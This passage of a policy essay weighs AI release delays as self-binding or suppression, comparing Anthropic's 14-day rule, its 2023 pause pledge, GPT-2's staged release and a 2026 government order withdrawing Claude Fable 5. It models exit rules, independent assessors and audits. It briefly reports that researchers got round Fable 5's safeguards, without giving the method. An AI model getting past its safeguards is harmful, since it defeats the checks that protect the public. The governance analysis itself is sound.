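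If a delay expires by default, its supporters have to make their case again to keep it, perhaps to people who were not there the first time. If it has no expiry date, its opponents have to find the votes to repeal it. But some good rules should never expire. The First Amendment has no expiry date, and would protect critics less well if Congress had to renew it every five years.

It matters who decides when a delay ends. A developer that can end its own delay at will has made only a plan, not a binding commitment. A rival or official who benefits from the delay has a reason to prolong it, so the decision is safer with someone who has no stake in it. Even so, people sometimes keep a promise that nobody else enforces. The flu researchers who announced a 60-day pause in 2012 decided for themselves when to resume, and they waited a year.

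One test is whether a restriction burdens the people who make it. If it does, they have less reason to use safety as a pretext. But judged this way, most ordinary legislation would unfairly look suspect. Lawmakers who imposed waiting periods on handgun buyers gave up almost nothing themselves, and the laws still appear to have reduced gun homicides.

One test is whether outsiders can check the restriction. Secrecy can hide a company's breach of its own promise or a government's lack of evidence against a company. But openness does not make a restriction fair. Maryland, for example, wrote its film censorship into public law.

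Self-binding can withstand criticism because the person bound has already accepted the restriction, whereas suppression often depends on silencing objections or denying people a way to appeal. But an appeal can also defeat a genuine commitment. If a patient who had agreed in advance to be treated during mania could suspend her treatment by appealing, she might spend her savings before the hearing. It would be better to hear her appeal quickly while treatment continues.

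### Five delays compared

The last column of the table covers the order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is discussed afterwards because it raises a different difficulty.

| Question | 14-day rule | Proposed 60- to 90-day law | 2023 pledge to pause | GPT-2's staged release | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Every frontier developer, willing or not | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, but not the officials who issued it |
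| Lapse or disagreement? | Partly a lapse (haste), partly a wish to study the model | A lapse for supporters, a disagreement for opponents | A lapse, under pressure from rivals | Neither; OpenAI wanted to learn more | A disagreement about the danger |
| Trigger chosen before the stakes were known? | Yes, in vague words | Yes, if Congress acts before the models exist | Yes, but some details were missing | No | No |
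| Expires unless renewed? | Each wait does; whether the rule does is unknown | Each wait does, unless an agency extends it; whether the law would is unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| Who ends it? | The calendar, though Anthropic can change the rule | The calendar, or the agency | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Commerce Department |
| Who pays? | Mostly Anthropic | All the developers it covers, unequally | Anthropic, if it had ever paused | OpenAI, and researchers who wanted the full model | Anthropic and its customers |
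| Can outsiders check? | No known arrangement | Unknown until there is a bill | The wording, but hardly the compliance | The dates, but not the standard | The dates, but not the evidence |
| Can people speak and appeal? | Staff can to some extent; outside appeal unknown | Speech yes; appeal unknown | Staff could report breaches from 2024; no known outside appeal | Speech yes; no known appeal | Speech yes; nobody tested it in court |

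One bad answer can undo several good ones, so counting the good answers in each column would be a mistake. The 2023 pledge does well on the first three questions because Anthropic bound itself, against a temptation it could foresee, before the models existed. The pledge was sincere enough in form to count as self-binding, but it did not bind for long because Anthropic kept the sole power to end it and used that power.

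OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 to gather information, so the distinction between a lapse and a disagreement does not cover this case. OpenAI did not claim to fear its own future weakness, and it was not trying to overrule anyone's settled view.

Several questions about the proposed law remain open because Amodei has published principles, not a bill. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants a clear procedure for blocking models that pose an unacceptable risk. That procedure might include a judge, a deadline and a burden of proof on the agency, or it might consist only of well-drafted paperwork.

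Of the cases in the table, the June order looks most like suppression. The government reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply and disclosed no specific threat, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic then had to negotiate an end to the restrictions, much as Maryland's cinema owners had to bring their own lawsuits. Lawfare adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That selectivity is a stronger sign of suppression than the short deadline, because a real emergency would explain the deadline but not why the government left similar models unrestricted.

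These answers do not prove that the order was wrong. It followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and a White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The order ended after 18 days. An official facing a genuine danger might have to act before a judge could read the papers. The *Freedman* conditions permit a brief restraint first but require proof soon afterwards. The government never publicly supplied that proof. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight objects that officials had set up a voluntary review ten days earlier and then used the "least answerable instrument" they had.

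The voluntary review would not have satisfied outsiders either. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes it as a classified benchmarking process, so the public could not have seen how a model failed. Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, written while the White House was still deciding how to approach Mythos, conceded that requiring permission for powerful models could be right "if implemented well". That is a fair position, and the eight questions are mostly about implementation.

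OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 looks more like self-binding, because the company agreed to it. But it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor, Anthropic, to withdraw its best models. A patient who signs a directive while her doctor threatens to detain her anyway has not really consented. Nobody outside the talks knows whether officials threatened OpenAI, or whether it would have limited the launch without Anthropic's example. The record shows a voluntary agreement, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI bound itself.

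### One law, two kinds of company

Suppose four of five frontier developers ask Congress to require a 60- to 90-day wait and the fifth opposes it. The resulting law would be a commitment device for the four, which are willing to wait if the others have to. It would be an order to the fifth, which has always thought the wait useless.

A description of the law as a whole can't settle whether it is self-binding or suppression, but lawmakers can ask how much of it depends on overruling the fifth company. They could let the four bind themselves by contract, with penalties only for those who sign, which is close to the arrangement Han and colleagues modelled. That would respect the fifth company's judgement, but it might also give that company the lead, and the four might then refuse to sign. If the danger falls on the public, a majority may reasonably impose the wait on everyone after an open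 debate. It should defend the law as a restriction on people who disagree, rather than claim that the industry is restraining itself.

The agency's power to extend the wait needs stronger safeguards than the wait itself. The first 60 to 90 days would apply to every qualifying model under a rule Congress had debated, but an extension would apply to one company because an official had decided its model was dangerous. This is much closer to what Maryland's censors did. A bill could let the agency extend a wait by a few days on its own authority and require it to persuade a judge before any longer extension. The company would keep the right to publish its side of the case, except for details that would help an attacker.

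### Paying for a delay while hiding it

A developer can bear all the losses from a delay and still prevent people from questioning it. Anthropic bore much of the loss from its four-month hold on Claude Mythos, but for about half of that time the public could not question the hold because they did not know the model existed.

A sacrifice is evidence that managers mean what they say, and open criticism helps to show whether they are right, so neither can make up for a lack of the other. A sincere company might give up $1 billion in sales to wait for a test that one of its engineers knows to be worthless, and the more it had given up, the less it might want to hear from her. She needs somewhere to take her objection even while the model is secret, such as an outside evaluator with the power to publish.

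A compulsory wait can have the opposite problem, where developers are consulted but the burden falls unevenly. Congress might hold long public hearings, listen to every small developer, and then pass a law that costs those developers far more than it costs the leading companies. An exemption or a longer deadline would help them more than another hearing.

### An exit for new evidence

The hardest conflict is over how easy it should be to end a delay. If it is easy, a minority that was right can correct the mistake, but managers who are merely tempted can also end the delay.

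The company from the January and June example shows how much depends on the design of the exit. Waiting costs it 10 in June and brings 15 in September, and it gives everything in the future a weight of 0.6. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that tests in May will reduce the benefit to 5. With a free exit, the company always releases in June, so the commitment is worth 0. With no exit, it always waits, and in January the commitment is worth

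0.6 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5) = 1.8.

Now suppose an independent assessor lets the company out only if the tests really have reduced the benefit. The company then waits when waiting is worthwhile and releases when it is not, and the commitment is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.4. Assessors make mistakes, of course. If this one reaches the wrong answer with probability e in either case, the value is

0.6 × (4 − 5e).

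An exit that relies on an assessor's judgment is better than no exit as long as the assessor's error rate, e, is below 20%. An assessor who is wrong one time in ten still raises the value to 2.1. One who is wrong three times in ten reduces it to 1.5, so the company would do better with no exit. The arrangement also works only if the company cannot dismiss the assessor.

With an exit of this kind, evidence can end the wait but temptation alone cannot. Managers who only want the June sales have nothing to show the assessor. A faction that has always put the benefit at 5 can look for evidence and bring it to her, but cannot end the wait by complaining more loudly or winning over a nervous chief executive. Its members also need to know what would count as evidence. Karnofsky suggests that critics of early safety commitments look at how often companies revise those commitments, and at whether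 the companies list the important open questions and eventually resolve them. A developer that published such a list with its waiting period would tell dissenters what they had to prove.

Delaying the exit also helps. If a decision to drop the wait takes effect only three months later, the company gains nothing by making it in June, because the wait would end before the decision took effect. Its staff can still argue for repeal at any time, and if they win, the repeal applies to the next model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, contains a small example. Officials could raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but a change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. A company in a hurry to launch could not escape by lobbying for a higher threshold that week. But a delayed exit is also slow when there is good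 evidence for dropping the wait, so it works best alongside an assessor who can act at once.

Expiry dates are useful if they fall at the right time. A company that reconsiders its waiting period on the day it finishes a model does so when the temptation to release early is greatest. It could hold the vote shortly after a release, when the next model is months away and nobody knows how good it will be. Everyone would get a regular chance to object, and the rule would stay fixed between votes.

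Requiring developers to give reasons makes it harder for them to drop a commitment quietly. Under the same bill, a large developer that made a material change to its safety framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic might have had to publish one when it removed its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, a change that drew little notice for seven months. But the developer could change the rule first and explain afterwards, when it might already have used the model. Publishing the reasons before the change would let staff and outsiders respond first.

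The bill would also require a yearly audit of whether the developer had followed its framework, by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. If Anthropic put the 14-day rule in that framework, the auditor would have to look for breaches. Anthropic could do most of this without waiting for Congress. It could promise that if it shortened the 14 days, the change would apply only to the model after next, and it could let METR approve an earlier exit if new evidence justified one. Its engineers could still argue that 14 days is too long or too short, but they could not change the rule for the model they were about to use.
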